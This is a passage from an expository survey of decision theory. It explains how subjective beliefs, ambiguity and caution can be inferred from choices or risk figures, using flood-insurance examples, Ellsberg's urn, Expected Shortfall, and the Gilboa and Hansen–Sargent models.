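One could object that an owner who treats every 0.10 as 0.02 has a mistaken belief, even about lotteries. *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk* (Gumen, Ok and Savochkin, 2014) develops this idea, starting from people who say things like "Roll the dice, I feel lucky today". The paper models a coin toss that pays 10 for heads and −5 for tails as an act together with the information that the two sides are equally likely. The agent takes this information into account but may evaluate the act differently from what the information suggests.

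Gumen and colleagues then let other prizes depend on the same toss and assume that the agent can rank all the resulting acts. They need only one further condition, a weak one, which is that the agent considers a lottery no better than getting its best outcome for certain and no worse than getting its worst. They can then derive distorted probabilities, meaning that the agent values a lottery by averaging utilities with weights that add up to 1 but may differ from the stated chances.

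They also prove that the distortion disappears if the agent ranks the acts attached to each lottery by expected utility under some belief, and never prefers an act whose outcomes are worse in every state. In the coin example, swapping the payoffs of heads and tails gives the agent the same information about the same prizes, so the model requires indifference between the two versions. An expected-utility maximizer can be indifferent only if they believe that heads has probability 1/2. As in the proof for bets, this argument extends to other lotteries by splitting likelier outcomes into equally likely parts.

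A gambler who feels lucky expects to win whichever side of the coin pays, so the feeling is about the prize, and no single belief about heads describes it. Similarly, no single belief describes the owner with the S-shaped T. If the flood can be either shallow or deep, with p = 0.05 each, this owner pays about 0.54 for 100 on each one separately, but 2 for 100 on any flood. If the weights were beliefs, the amounts for the shallow and deep floods would add up to the amount for any flood. It therefore seems better to call such weights an attitude to p than a belief that differs from p, although Gumen and colleagues describe them as beliefs about the outcomes of a lottery.

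### When p covers only some events

An evaluator may have a reliable probability p for some events but not for others. Kopylov describes an urn with 100 blue, green, red and yellow balls. You know that 60 are blue or green and that 60 are blue or yellow. The chance of "blue or green" is therefore 0.6 and that of "green or red" is 0.4, but there could be anywhere from 20 to 60 blue balls, and so from 0 to 40 green ones. The overlap of two events, here "green", may therefore not have a known probability even when both events do.

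Kopylov calls a class of events a *mosaic* if it contains the certain event, the complement of each of its events, and the union of any members of a partition made up of its events. The proof for bets combines only members of a single partition, so it also works on a mosaic that contains partitions into arbitrarily many equally likely events. The evaluator can then require q = p on the events in the mosaic and leave the agent's other choices unrestricted.

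*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) restricts the second axiom in a similar way. Its condition, *partial law invariance*, requires two acts with the same distribution to have equal value only if both depend on events whose probabilities are not in doubt. The paper's example is a firm with plenty of data on ordinary property claims but little on a recently listed stock.

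For instance, an insurer's model might give both a burglary and a flood a probability of 0.10. The burglary figure is reliable, but the true probability of a flood could be as high as 0.20. If the insurer plans for the highest expected loss consistent with its evidence, it treats a possible loss of 100 as an expected loss of 10 for burglary and 20 for flood. It fails full law invariance but satisfies the partial version. An evaluator who tested it for the full version might conclude that it ignores p, when it only doubts p where the data are thin. Shen and colleagues cite 2008, when questionable models of mortgage defaults led to capital requirements that were too low for many companies to stay solvent.

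If more money is always at least as good as less, partial law invariance is equivalent to a rule that is easier to defend to the agent. The rule applies when f and g depend only on events with reliable probabilities. If, for every amount of money, f is at least as likely as g to leave the agent with that amount or more, the agent should find f at least as good as g.

### The average for certain

The third axiom concerns acts that pay money. For every act f, the agent finds receiving the average payoff of f under p for certain at least as good as f itself. If p gives a flood probability 0.10, an owner who satisfies the axiom finds losing 10 for certain at least as good as risking a flood that costs 100.

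If the agent maximizes expected utility and the utility function u is smooth and increasing, this axiom forces q = p even with two states. Suppose q and p differ. Then there is an event A with q(A) > p(A), because if q(A) is too low, q is too high for the opposite event. Write q and p for the two probabilities of A. Starting from a certain wealth w, offer a bet that wins ε(1 − p) if A happens and loses εp otherwise. Its average under p is zero, so the agent should be willing to refuse it. But its expected utility is

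$$q\,u\big(w+\varepsilon(1-p)\big)+(1-q)\,u(w-\varepsilon p)=u(w)+\varepsilon\,u'(w)\,(q-p)+\text{terms of order }\varepsilon^2.$$

When ε is small enough, the term with q − p is larger than the rest, and the agent strictly prefers the bet.

The size of the bet matters because risk aversion can hide a small mismatch between an owner's belief and p. Suppose an owner with a wealth of 100 and square-root utility believes that a flood has probability 0.09, while p is 0.10. The owner refuses a bet that wins 10 in a dry year and loses 90 in a flood, because the bet has an expected utility of 9.83 and keeping 100 gives 10. The owner accepts a tenth of the same bet, which wins 1 or loses 9, because its expected utility is 10.004.

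The axiom also requires the agent to be risk-averse. An agent who enjoyed gambling would sometimes prefer the act to its average and so violate the axiom, even with correct beliefs (q = p).

Smoothness is a substantial assumption. Someone who weighs losses from their present wealth twice as heavily as gains has a kink in their utility at that wealth, whatever it is. With p = 0.10, such a person refuses every bet that is fair under p if they believe the probability of a flood is between about 0.053 and 0.18. The third axiom would then not rule out a belief of 0.06.

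### Beliefs read at certainty

In 1969 Yaari pointed out that one can read a person's belief from the small trades they would accept when their wealth is certain. Draw a graph with wealth after a flood on one axis and wealth in a dry year on the other. An indifference curve joins points that the owner finds equally good. For an expected-utility maximizer, the rate at which the owner would exchange a little dry-year money for flood money is

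$$\frac{q\,u'(w_{\text{flood}})}{(1-q)\,u'(w_{\text{dry}})}.$$

If wealth is the same in both states, the two marginal utilities cancel and the rate equals the odds of a flood. An owner with q = 0.02 would accept 49 after a flood for each 1 given up in a dry year, while an owner with q = 0.10 would accept 9. If wealth differs between the states, the rate depends on both belief and risk aversion. An uninsured owner with square-root utility and a wealth of 125, of which a flood would take 100, believes the probability of a flood is 0.02 but trades as though it were 0.044.

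Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018), in *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, combine this slope with a strict form of the third axiom. If P is the probability given by the slope at a sure amount x, the agent must strictly prefer x to any other act whose average under P is x. On the graph, the indifference curve through x lies above its tangent line at x everywhere except at x itself.

Their condition does not require expected utility. In one of their examples, the agent values an act by applying an increasing function g to its expected utility under P and to its average payoff, then adding the two results. An act that is not constant has a lower expected utility than its average payoff received for certain, so replacing that certain payoff with the act lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The agent is law-invariant under P and satisfies the strict axiom, although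 for some choices of g they do not always like mixing two acts that they find equally good.

Economists use beliefs at certainty to explain when people should bet with each other. Suppose two neighbours' combined income is the same whether or not there is a flood. If both satisfy the strict axiom with the same p, cancelling any bet between them and giving each person their p-average uses the same total and makes both better off. If their slopes at certainty differ, a small enough bet makes both better off. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and Ex Ante Trade*, prove a general version for people who prefer smoother consumption across states. When the total is certain, full insurance is efficient if and only if these people have at least one belief in common.

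The wording is "some" because an indifference curve may have a kink at certainty, which allows several slopes. The indifference curve of the owner with T(r) = r² has such a kink. This owner satisfies the third axiom for every p between 0.01 and 0.19, not just for p = 0.10, so the axiom gives a range of probabilities, whereas law invariance gives only one.

The owner with the S-shaped T satisfies the first two axioms but fails the third, because they would rather face the flood than lose 10 for certain. Their slope at certainty suggests a belief of 0.02. They would gladly sell cover of 100 to a risk-neutral neighbour for 5, and the neighbour would buy it, although both accept p = 0.10. Beißner and colleagues prove that efficient bets of this kind can arise when just one rank-dependent agent joins any number of expected-utility maximizers with the same p, so a bet between two people does not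 prove that their beliefs differ.

### Recovering a bank's probabilities from its risk figures

A regulator may know the formula a bank uses for its risk figures but not the probabilities the bank puts into it. Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, ask how to work out those probabilities from the figures alone. Their "reference measure" is the bank's own probability P, which a regulator would compare with a separate probability p.

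Take *Expected Shortfall*, which international banking rules use for market risk. At level α, it is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_s(X)\,ds.$$

Here $\mathrm{VaR}_s(X)$, the *Value-at-Risk*, is the smallest amount that the loss X does not exceed with probability at least s. The banking rules set α = 0.975, so the worst cases have a total probability of 0.025. For a position that loses 1 if event A happens and nothing otherwise, Expected Shortfall is P(A)/0.025 if P(A) is at most 0.025, and 1 if P(A) is higher.

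Suppose the bank's model gives a flood a probability of 0.10. The reported figure for losing 1 in a flood is 1, from which the regulator can infer only that this probability is at least 0.025. The regulator can learn more by dividing the flood into ranges of river height and asking for a figure for each range.

| River height in the flood | Bank's probability, unknown to the regulator | Reported Expected Shortfall |
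|---|---|---|
| Lowest range | 0.024 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.022 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.020 | 0.80 |
| Fourth | 0.018 | 0.72 |
| Highest range | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| Total | 0.100 | 4.00 |

Multiplying the total, 4.00, by 0.025 gives 0.10. If the regulator had merged the first range with the second and the third with the fourth, the figures would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, and the answer 0.066. Pieces that are too large always make the answer too low, so the regulator should keep dividing until the total stops rising.

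This works even if the regulator does not know α. If the regulator finely divides all the states, floods and dry years together, the total is 1/(1 − α) = 40, so α is 0.975. The flood's share of that total is 4/40 = 0.10.

Liebrich and Wang's general method covers many other law-invariant risk formulas. It considers every way of assigning weights to events, adding up over separate events, such that the weighted total loss of a position never exceeds the bank's figure for it. If this collection has a least upper bound, the bound is a constant multiple of P, which for Expected Shortfall is 40P. This is again because equally likely events are interchangeable. Rearranging any set of weights in the collection among equally likely events gives another set in the collection, so the bound must assign those events the same weight.

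The method can also show that a bank does not use a single probability. If the bound is neither zero nor a multiple of a suitable atomless probability, the bank's figures cannot be law-invariant. If the bound is such a multiple, that probability is the only candidate, and the regulator can test it by looking for two positions that have the same distribution under it but different figures.

With the *entropic risk measure*, $\frac{1}{c}\ln E_P[e^{cX}]$, where X is the loss and a higher c means more caution, the regulator can recover the probability from small positions instead of small events, as with the small bet from certainty. Suppose c = 1 and a flood has probability 0.10 under P. The figure for losing 1 in a flood is 0.159, well above the probability. The figure for losing 0.01 is 0.1005 per unit lost, and it approaches 0.10 as the position shrinks.

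The method fails when there are atoms, because the regulator cannot divide them. If the flood is a single state, the figure for Expected Shortfall stays at 1. Liebrich and Wang also give an example with two states of probability 2/3 and 1/3, in which a position's risk figure is its loss in the second state. No two different positions have the same distribution, so the figures are trivially law-invariant, but the method gives the second state probability 1.

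The basic method fails for Value-at-Risk for a different reason. At a level of 0.99, the Value-at-Risk of losing 1 if A happens is 1 when P(A) is above 0.01, and 0 otherwise. If the regulator divides the flood into events with probability at most 0.01 each, every event has a Value-at-Risk of 0, so the total is 0 whatever the flood's probability.

The zeros and ones are still enough to find P. Suppose A and B cannot happen together and have probabilities 0.006 and 0.005. Both have a figure of 0, but "A or B" has a figure of 1, so their probabilities add up to more than 0.01. The regulator then checks whether there is a third event C, separate from A, for which "B or C" has a figure of 1 but "A or C" has a figure of 0. If there is none, A counts as at least as likely as B, and its probability must be above 0.005. Liebrich and Wang repeat this step to get thresholds of 0.0025, 0.00125 and so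 on, until they can measure pieces as small as they need and add them up.

They stress that these results are theoretical and do not provide a practical algorithm. A real bank reports figures for a limited number of positions, but the method needs a figure for every event. The figures also reveal only the model behind the bank's reports, and the bank's traders may act on different probabilities.

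The table sets out what each condition delivers when money is worth the same in every state.

| Axiom or data | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers the bet that p makes likelier | Expected utility, atomless p | q = p |
| The same | Expected utility, two states | q and p agree on which state is likelier |
| Acts with the same distribution under p are equally good | Expected utility, atomless p | q = p |
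| The same | Rank-dependent utility, atomless p | The agent accepts p but may weight it |
| The p-average for certain is at least as good as the act | Expected utility, smooth increasing u | q = p, and the agent is risk-averse |
| The same | Kinked preferences | A range of probabilities may pass |
| Expected Shortfall for every event | Atomless P | The figures reveal P and α |
| Value-at-Risk for every event | Atomless P | The basic method gives zero, but halving the threshold reveals P |

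## When the reference is a set of probabilities

When the evidence is consistent with flood probabilities both above and below 0.05, an evaluator can keep all of them as a *set of priors* instead of picking one. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows that agents may not have a single belief either.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and a winning bet on its colour pays 100.

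| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If they had a probabilistic belief q, the first preference would mean that q(red) > q(black). The second would mean that q(black) + q(yellow) > q(red) + q(yellow), so q(black) > q(red), which contradicts the first. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) reports that most people's choices in experiments of this kind do not fit any probabilistic belief.

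Rank-dependent utility can't explain these choices, because someone who weights a single belief still prefers to bet on the more likely event. State-dependent utility can't explain them either, because it only changes how much yellow counts, and yellow counts equally in both bets in the second comparison.

Economists call this lack of a known probability *ambiguity*. Suppose a person treats every mix of black and yellow as possible and judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That person prefers red (1/3) to black (0), and "black or yellow" (2/3) to "red or yellow" (1/3), as many people do.

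### Choices one can defend

In their 2010 paper on objective and subjective rationality, Gilboa and colleagues describe one agent with two preference relations. In the *objective relation*, $f\succsim^* g$ means that the agent can convince others that act $f$ is at least as good as act $g$. In the *subjective relation*, $f\succsim^\wedge g$ means that others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong to choose $f$ over $g$. The objective relation can leave two acts unranked, but the subjective relation has to rank every pair because the agent must eventually choose.

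In a 2008 draft, Gilboa and colleagues compare the two relations to criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits by default unless the prosecution proves guilt, whereas a civil court has no default and must decide for one side, even when its reasons are weaker.

The acts are of Anscombe and Aumann's kind, with a lottery in each state. The mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives f's lottery with chance α and h's lottery otherwise. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state. Both relations satisfy four basic conditions, and each has two of its own:

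| Condition | In symbols | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Every act is as good as itself, and preferences are transitive | $f\succsim f$; if $f\succsim g$ and $g\succsim h$, then $f\succsim h$ | Both |
| An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | If $f(s)\succsim g(s)$ for all s, then $f\succsim g$ | Both |
| Rankings do not jump when the proportions of a mixture change slightly | The values of α with $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g\succsim h$ form a closed set, and so do those with $h\succsim\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$ | Both |
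| The agent is not indifferent between all acts | $f\succ g$ for some f and g | Both |
| The agent can compare any two constant acts | $x\succsim^* y$ or $y\succsim^* x$ | Objective |
| *Independence*: mixing both acts with a third does not change their ranking | $f\succsim^* g$ exactly when $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)h\succsim^*\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h$ | Objective |
| The agent can compare any two acts | $f\succsim^\wedge g$ or $g\succsim^\wedge f$ | Subjective |
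| *C-independence*: mixing both acts with a constant act does not change their ranking | The same formula for $\succsim^\wedge$, with h constant | Subjective |

The urn shows why the subjective relation has the weaker form of independence. Someone who knows nothing about the 60 balls may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these bets gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The person can sensibly prefer the coin toss to either bet, although independence would require indifference. C-independence allows this preference because it applies only to mixtures with constant acts, which cannot remove ambiguity in this way.

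### What each axiom contributes

The conditions on the objective relation imply a *unanimity rule*, which the economist Truman Bewley introduced. There is a set of priors C\* and a utility u such that

$$f\succsim^* g \iff E_p[u(f)]\ge E_p[u(g)]\ \text{ for every } p\in C^*.$$

Here $E_p[u(f)]$ is f's expected utility under p. The subjective relation follows a *worst-case rule* if we add the condition that mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent worse off:

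$$f\succsim^\wedge g \iff \min_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)]\ge\min_{p\in C}E_p[u(g)].$$

So far C and C\* could be quite different sets, and the two relations could even have different utilities. Gilboa and colleagues connect them with two more axioms:

- *Consistency*: if $f\succsim^* g$, then $f\succsim^\wedge g$. The agent never chooses against a preference they can prove.
- *Caution*: if x is constant and $g\succsim^* x$ does not hold, then $x\succsim^\wedge g$. The agent takes the constant act unless they can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good.

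Together these make the utilities equivalent and the two sets identical. They also make the condition about mixing equally good acts unnecessary. To see how, let m be the lowest expected utility of g over C\*:

1. Take a constant act worth exactly m. Under every prior g is at least as good, so by Consistency the agent values g at m or more.
2. Take a constant act worth slightly more than m. It beats g under at least one prior, so by Caution the agent values g at no more than this act. Since the act can be worth as little above m as we like, the agent values g at m or less.

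Consistency keeps the agent from being more pessimistic than the worst case in C\*, and Caution keeps them from being less pessimistic. If the subjective relation follows the worst-case rule and satisfies Consistency but not Caution, C lies inside C\* but may be much smaller.

A slightly stronger axiom, *Default to Certainty*, requires the agent to strictly prefer the constant act whenever Caution applies. The subjective relation then only needs to be complete, transitive and continuous for the same result to hold.

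### A flood probability between 0.03 and 0.12

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a flood between 0.03 and 0.12. A flood still costs a risk-neutral owner 100, so the expected loss from declining insurance is between 3 and 12.

| Price of full cover | Value of insuring | Value of declining | Objective relation | Subjective relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −12 to −3 | Insure | Insure |
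| 5 | −5 | −12 to −3 | No ranking | Insure |
| 15 | −15 | −12 to −3 | Decline | Decline |

Under every probability in the range, insuring is better at a premium of 2 and declining is better at a premium of 15. At a premium of 5, insuring is better only if p is above 0.05, so the owner cannot prove either choice right. The worst case for declining is −12, compared with −5 for insuring, so an owner who satisfies Caution buys the insurance.

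This owner would pay up to 12 for insurance but only 3 for a ticket that pays 100 if there is a flood. Their matching probabilities are 0.03 for a flood and 0.88 for a dry year, which add up to 0.91. The 0.09 shortfall from 1 is the width of the range, and the evaluator can recover both ends, 0.03 and 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. The earlier owner with T(r) = r² also paid more for insurance than for bets, but that owner's matching probabilities, 0.10 and 0.90, add up to 1.

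A set of priors also changes what the evaluator can conclude about an owner with a single belief q. Such an owner satisfies Consistency only if q lies in the range, so an owner with q = 0.02 violates Consistency. At a price of 2.50, this owner declines to buy, although buying is better under every probability the evidence allows. At a price of 5, the owner also declines, but so would a hydrologist who estimates 0.03, so the evaluator cannot prove that the choice was wrong.

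### Updating a set of priors

Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, extend the model to an agent who learns that an event E has happened. Write fEg for the act that gives f's outcomes if E happens and g's outcomes otherwise. Two axioms connect what the agent can prove beforehand with what they choose afterwards:

- If $fEg\succsim^* g$, the agent finds f at least as good as g after learning E.
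- If x is constant and $fEx\succsim^* x$ does not hold, the agent strictly prefers x to f after learning E.

If E has positive probability under every prior, these axioms imply that the agent updates each prior separately by Bayes's theorem and then applies the worst-case rule to the new set,

$$C_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E): p\in C\,\}.$$

Suppose heavy snow falls in 60 per cent of winters before a flood and 20 per cent of winters before a dry year. After heavy snow, the range for the probability of a flood moves from 0.03–0.12 to 0.085–0.29. The new range is wider, but it lies entirely above 0.05, so the owner can now prove that a policy priced at 5 is worth buying. After light snow, the range is 0.015–0.064, which still contains 0.05, so the objective relation still does not rank the two acts.

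Under the worst-case rule, news can make people abandon their own plans. Before the draw from Ellsberg's urn, the rule favours "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because their lowest chances of winning are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose you then learn that the ball is not yellow. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the rule favours "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. You therefore know in advance that the rule will either favour switching or be indifferent. But before the draw, the rule favours not hearing the news, because keeping the first bet has a 2/3 chance of winning, while a plan to switch may have only a 1/3 chance.

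Faro and Lefort accept this for the subjective relation, because the agent uses the worst case only when forced to choose. They think only preferences the agent can prove need to survive the news, and these do survive if the objective relation also uses $C_E$. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition on the set of priors that prevents such reversals, but the set for Ellsberg's urn does not meet it. An evaluator who holds an agent to the worst-case rule must therefore decide whether to judge the plan or the later choice.

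### Objections to Caution

Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation but describe Caution as much more demanding. Under Caution, the owner buys at a price of 11, although the policy is a good deal only if p is above 0.11. The most the owner would pay also depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate. If one more hydrologist gives 0.40 and nobody can rule it out, that amount rises from 12 to 40, however many hydrologists disagree.

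Giraud and Tallon (2009) point out in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?* that whether planning for the worst case is too pessimistic depends on where the set of probabilities comes from. It is extreme if the set contains every probability that fits the evidence, but not if the agent has already narrowed the set down. An owner may also have good reason to distrust the experts behind a published range.

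What counts as hard evidence is also partly a choice, which Gilboa and colleagues compare to choosing a significance level in statistics. This choice can determine whether the same records are enough to justify buying insurance. For a street with 4 floods in 40 years, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.24, and the objective relation does not rank the acts at a price of 5. A 50 per cent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.15, and the owner should buy under every probability in it.

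Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, replaces Caution with a weaker axiom, *Weak Caution*. For each constant act x, there must be a constant act y, at least as good as x, that the agent finds at least as good as any act they cannot prove to be at least as good as x. Caution is the special case in which y is x. Weak Caution allows many rules besides the worst-case rule, including some that penalise departures from one favoured model. The agent still uses the whole set of priors, but need not give full weight to the most pessimistic one. Cerreia-Vioglio also shows that weakening C-independence while keeping Caution still gives the worst-case rule, so the agent's extreme pessimism comes from Caution.

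*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) alpha-MEU* gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. An owner who weights the two equally would pay up to 7.50 for cover.

### When the agent uses only part of the set

Gajdos and colleagues include the evidence in the model. Their agent ranks pairs (P, f), where P is the set of probabilities that the evidence allows and f is an act. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. "Bet on black" is the same act for both urns, but P differs. The agent values each pair at

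$$V(P,f)=\min_{p\in\varphi(P)}E_p[u(f)],$$

where φ(P) is a set that the agent selects from P. The working paper by Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2006), which has the same title, includes an axiom similar to Consistency: if f is at least as good as g under each probability in P, the agent must find it at least as good given P as a whole. There is no equivalent of Caution, so φ(P) can be anything from a single probability to all of P.

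With further axioms, the agent shrinks P towards its centre s(P):

$$\varphi(P)=(1-\varepsilon)\{s(P)\}+\varepsilon P.$$

The number ε, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's *imprecision aversion*. The centre of a range is its midpoint, which is 0.075 for the flood.

| ε | Probabilities the owner uses | Most they pay for full cover | Most they pay for 100 if it floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
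| 0.5 | 0.0525 to 0.0975 | 9.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 12 | 3 |

At a price of 10, the owner with ε = 0.5 declines and the owner with ε = 1 buys. Neither choice contradicts the evidence. Caution would rule out declining, because the first owner cannot prove that it is at least as good as buying.

An evaluator who knows P can work out ε from a single matching probability. If the owner's matching probability for a flood is 0.0525, it is halfway between the centre of the range, 0.075, and the lower end, 0.03, so ε = 0.5. Matching probabilities do not depend on attitudes to risk, so the evaluator can compare the imprecision aversion of two owners even if one is much more risk-averse.

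The centre has the same weakness as the principle of indifference. When the evaluator knows nothing about the river, the centre's probability of a flood depends on how the evaluator divides up the states. Gajdos and colleagues do not require people to bet in the same way on an urn with two possible colours as on one with five. That is reasonable for urns, because the colours are part of the description, but the evaluator chooses the states of a river.

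Arad and Gayer (2010), in *Imprecise Datasets as a Source for Ambiguity*, object that statistical information rarely comes as a set of priors. In their example, a treatment worked for 30 of 50 patients, and the records of another 20 are lost. The success rate for all 70 patients could be anywhere from 30/70 ≈ 0.43 to 50/70 ≈ 0.71. In their experiment, participants with precise data were neutral towards ambiguity, while those with imprecise data were averse to it. An evaluator can still derive a range of probabilities from incomplete records, but has to show how.

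### Separating perceived ambiguity from the attitude to it

Choices alone may not reveal whether an agent sees much ambiguity or strongly dislikes it. Suppose one owner has evidence for a range of 0.03 to 0.12 and has ε = 0.5, while another has evidence for 0.0525 to 0.0975 and satisfies Caution. Both use the range 0.0525 to 0.0975, so they make the same choices at every price. The evaluator can distinguish them only by learning what evidence each has.

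Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, shows how to separate the two from choices in a different model, which does not use the worst case. In *smooth ambiguity*, introduced by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in 2005, the agent gives each possible probability p a weight μ(p) and values an act by

$$\sum_p \mu(p)\,\Phi\big(E_p[u(f)]\big).$$

The probabilities and their weights describe the ambiguity that the agent perceives. The curve Φ describes the agent's attitude to that ambiguity. If the agent dislikes ambiguity, Φ flattens as expected utility rises.

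Suppose the dike may be sound, worn or cracked, and the owner thinks the probability of a flood is 0.03, 0.06 or 0.12 in these three cases. The evaluator pays in chances of a fixed prize, so that attitudes to risk do not matter, and runs two kinds of test:

1. *Transfers within one condition of the dike.* The evaluator slightly raises the owner's chance of the prize if the dike is worn and a flood comes, and lowers it by r times as much if the dike is worn and the year is dry. The owner is indifferent to this change, and to its reverse, when r = 0.06/0.94 ≈ 0.064. This reveals the owner's probability of a flood if the dike is worn.
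2. *Changes across conditions.* The evaluator raises the owner's chance of the prize if the dike is cracked and finds what reduction if it is sound would exactly offset this. Many such comparisons reveal the weights on the three conditions and the shape of Φ.

Ozbek lets both the perceived ambiguity and the attitude depend on how well off the agent is. In experiments in 2019, Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido found that people's aversion to ambiguity tends to fall as they become better off. This could happen because they see less ambiguity or because they mind it less. Repeating the two tests at different levels of utility can show which has changed.

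The method requires at least three groups of states, such as the three conditions of the dike, and these groups must stay the same at every level of utility. Every state must also have a positive probability. If Φ is a straight line, the evaluator can recover only an overall probability for each state.

The payments depend on which p was right, so someone must also be able to find that out. An engineer can inspect a dike, and an experimenter can count the balls in an urn. But if the three probabilities come from different curves fitted to the same flood records, perhaps nobody will ever know which curve was correct, and then the evaluator cannot settle the bets.

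## Beliefs that shift with what is at stake

A set of priors stays the same however much the owner stands to lose. Other agents start from a single probability, perhaps the evaluator's own p = 0.10, but their choices shift with the size of the possible loss. When they have more to lose, some choose as if a flood were more likely and others as if it were less likely. The probability an evaluator infers from their choices therefore depends on what is at stake.

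### A best guess that the owner does not fully trust

In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a rule from control engineering for someone who has a best guess p but fears that it is wrong. This person considers every other probability q, and takes it less seriously the further it is from p. The value of an act is

$$V(f)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s))+\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

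where D(q‖p) is the KL divergence and λ is a positive number, the *penalty*. One can imagine an opponent who picks q to make the act look as bad as possible, but has to pay for moving away from p. The higher the penalty, the more the owner trusts p, and with an infinite penalty the rule is expected utility under p. Economists call these *multiplier preferences*.

To find the minimum, define a new probability

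$$q^*(s)=\frac{p(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_s p(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\lambda}.$$

For any q, the expression in the curly brackets then equals

$$\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,q^*)-\lambda\ln Z.$$

The first term is zero when q = q\* and positive otherwise. So q\* is the worst-case probability, and the act is worth

$$V(f)=-\lambda\ln\sum_s p(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\lambda}.$$

The worst case multiplies each state's probability by an exponential of the loss in that state, then rescales so that the total is 1.

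Suppose the penalty is 50 and the uninsured owner would lose 100 in a flood. Then

$$Z=0.10\,e^{2}+0.90\approx 1.639,\qquad q^*(\text{flood})=\frac{0.739}{1.639}\approx 0.45,\qquad V=-50\ln 1.639\approx -24.7.$$

A policy costs the same whether or not the river floods, so its value does not depend on q. The owner will therefore pay up to 24.7 for full cover. An evaluator who assumed ordinary risk neutrality would infer a belief of about 0.25.

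### Why 0.10 can still be the belief

The figures 0.45 and 0.25 both change with the size of the possible loss:

| Loss in a flood | Worst-case probability | Most the owner pays for full cover | Price per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 1.09 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 0.232 | 7.93 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.451 | 24.7 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.858 | 92.5 | 0.462 |

If the owner with 100 at risk buys cover one small slice at a time, the first slice is worth 0.45 per unit to them. The last is worth 0.10, because by then almost nothing is at risk. The 0.247 figure is the average over all the slices.

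The worst-case probability also depends on which outcome is bad for the owner. Suppose the house is fully insured and someone offers the owner a ticket that pays 100 if the river floods. A dry year is now the bad outcome, so the worst-case probability of a flood drops to 0.015, and the owner pays at most 4.5 for the ticket. Nobody believes that the probability of a flood is both 0.015 and 0.45. It makes more sense to treat these numbers as steps in a cautious calculation and 0.10 as the owner's belief about how likely a flood is.

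An evaluator can still check whether the caution is excessive by comparing the worst case with the street's record. At a yearly flood probability of 0.45, the street would be expected to have about 18 floods in 40 years, but it had 4. With a penalty of about 96, the worst case would be 0.24, the top of the 95 per cent interval for the street's record, and the owner would pay up to 16. Hansen and Sargent use a similar check, based on how easily data could distinguish the worst case from the best guess.

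### Doubt about p or ordinary risk aversion

V ranks acts in the same way as the expected value of $-e^{-u/\lambda}$ under p. So a second, risk-averse owner who fully trusts p = 0.10 and has utility $-e^{-x/50}$ for money x would also pay 24.7 for cover and 4.5 for the ticket. Strzalecki (2011) points out in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that choices among acts that give a definite prize in each state cannot separate the two kinds of owner. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs lotteries with known chances. The owner who doubts p would pay at most 10 to escape a known 0.10 chance of losing 100, while the risk-averse owner would again pay 24.7.

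Strzalecki therefore uses Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which give a lottery in each state. He begins with conditions that Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 2006, which are those for the worst-case rule over a set of priors with C-independence weakened. Under the weaker condition, if the agent mixes two acts with the same constant act, replacing that constant act with another in the same proportion does not change the ranking. Agents who satisfy these conditions have *variational preferences*. They value each act at the minimum, over all q, of its expected utility plus a penalty that depends on q and need not involve KL divergence. The worst-case rule over a fixed set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

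He then adds Savage's sure-thing principle and a technical condition for infinitely many states. If at least three mutually exclusive events matter to the agent, only multiplier preferences satisfy all the conditions. The sure-thing principle makes the value of an act an average of φ(u) under p, for some curve φ. Under the condition on constant acts, adding the same amount of utility to two acts never changes their ranking. Only an exponential or linear φ has this property, and a linear φ gives expected utility. The preferences determine p uniquely, and they determine λ once the evaluator has fixed a scale for utility. An evaluator who observes enough choices could therefore recover the owner's 0.10.

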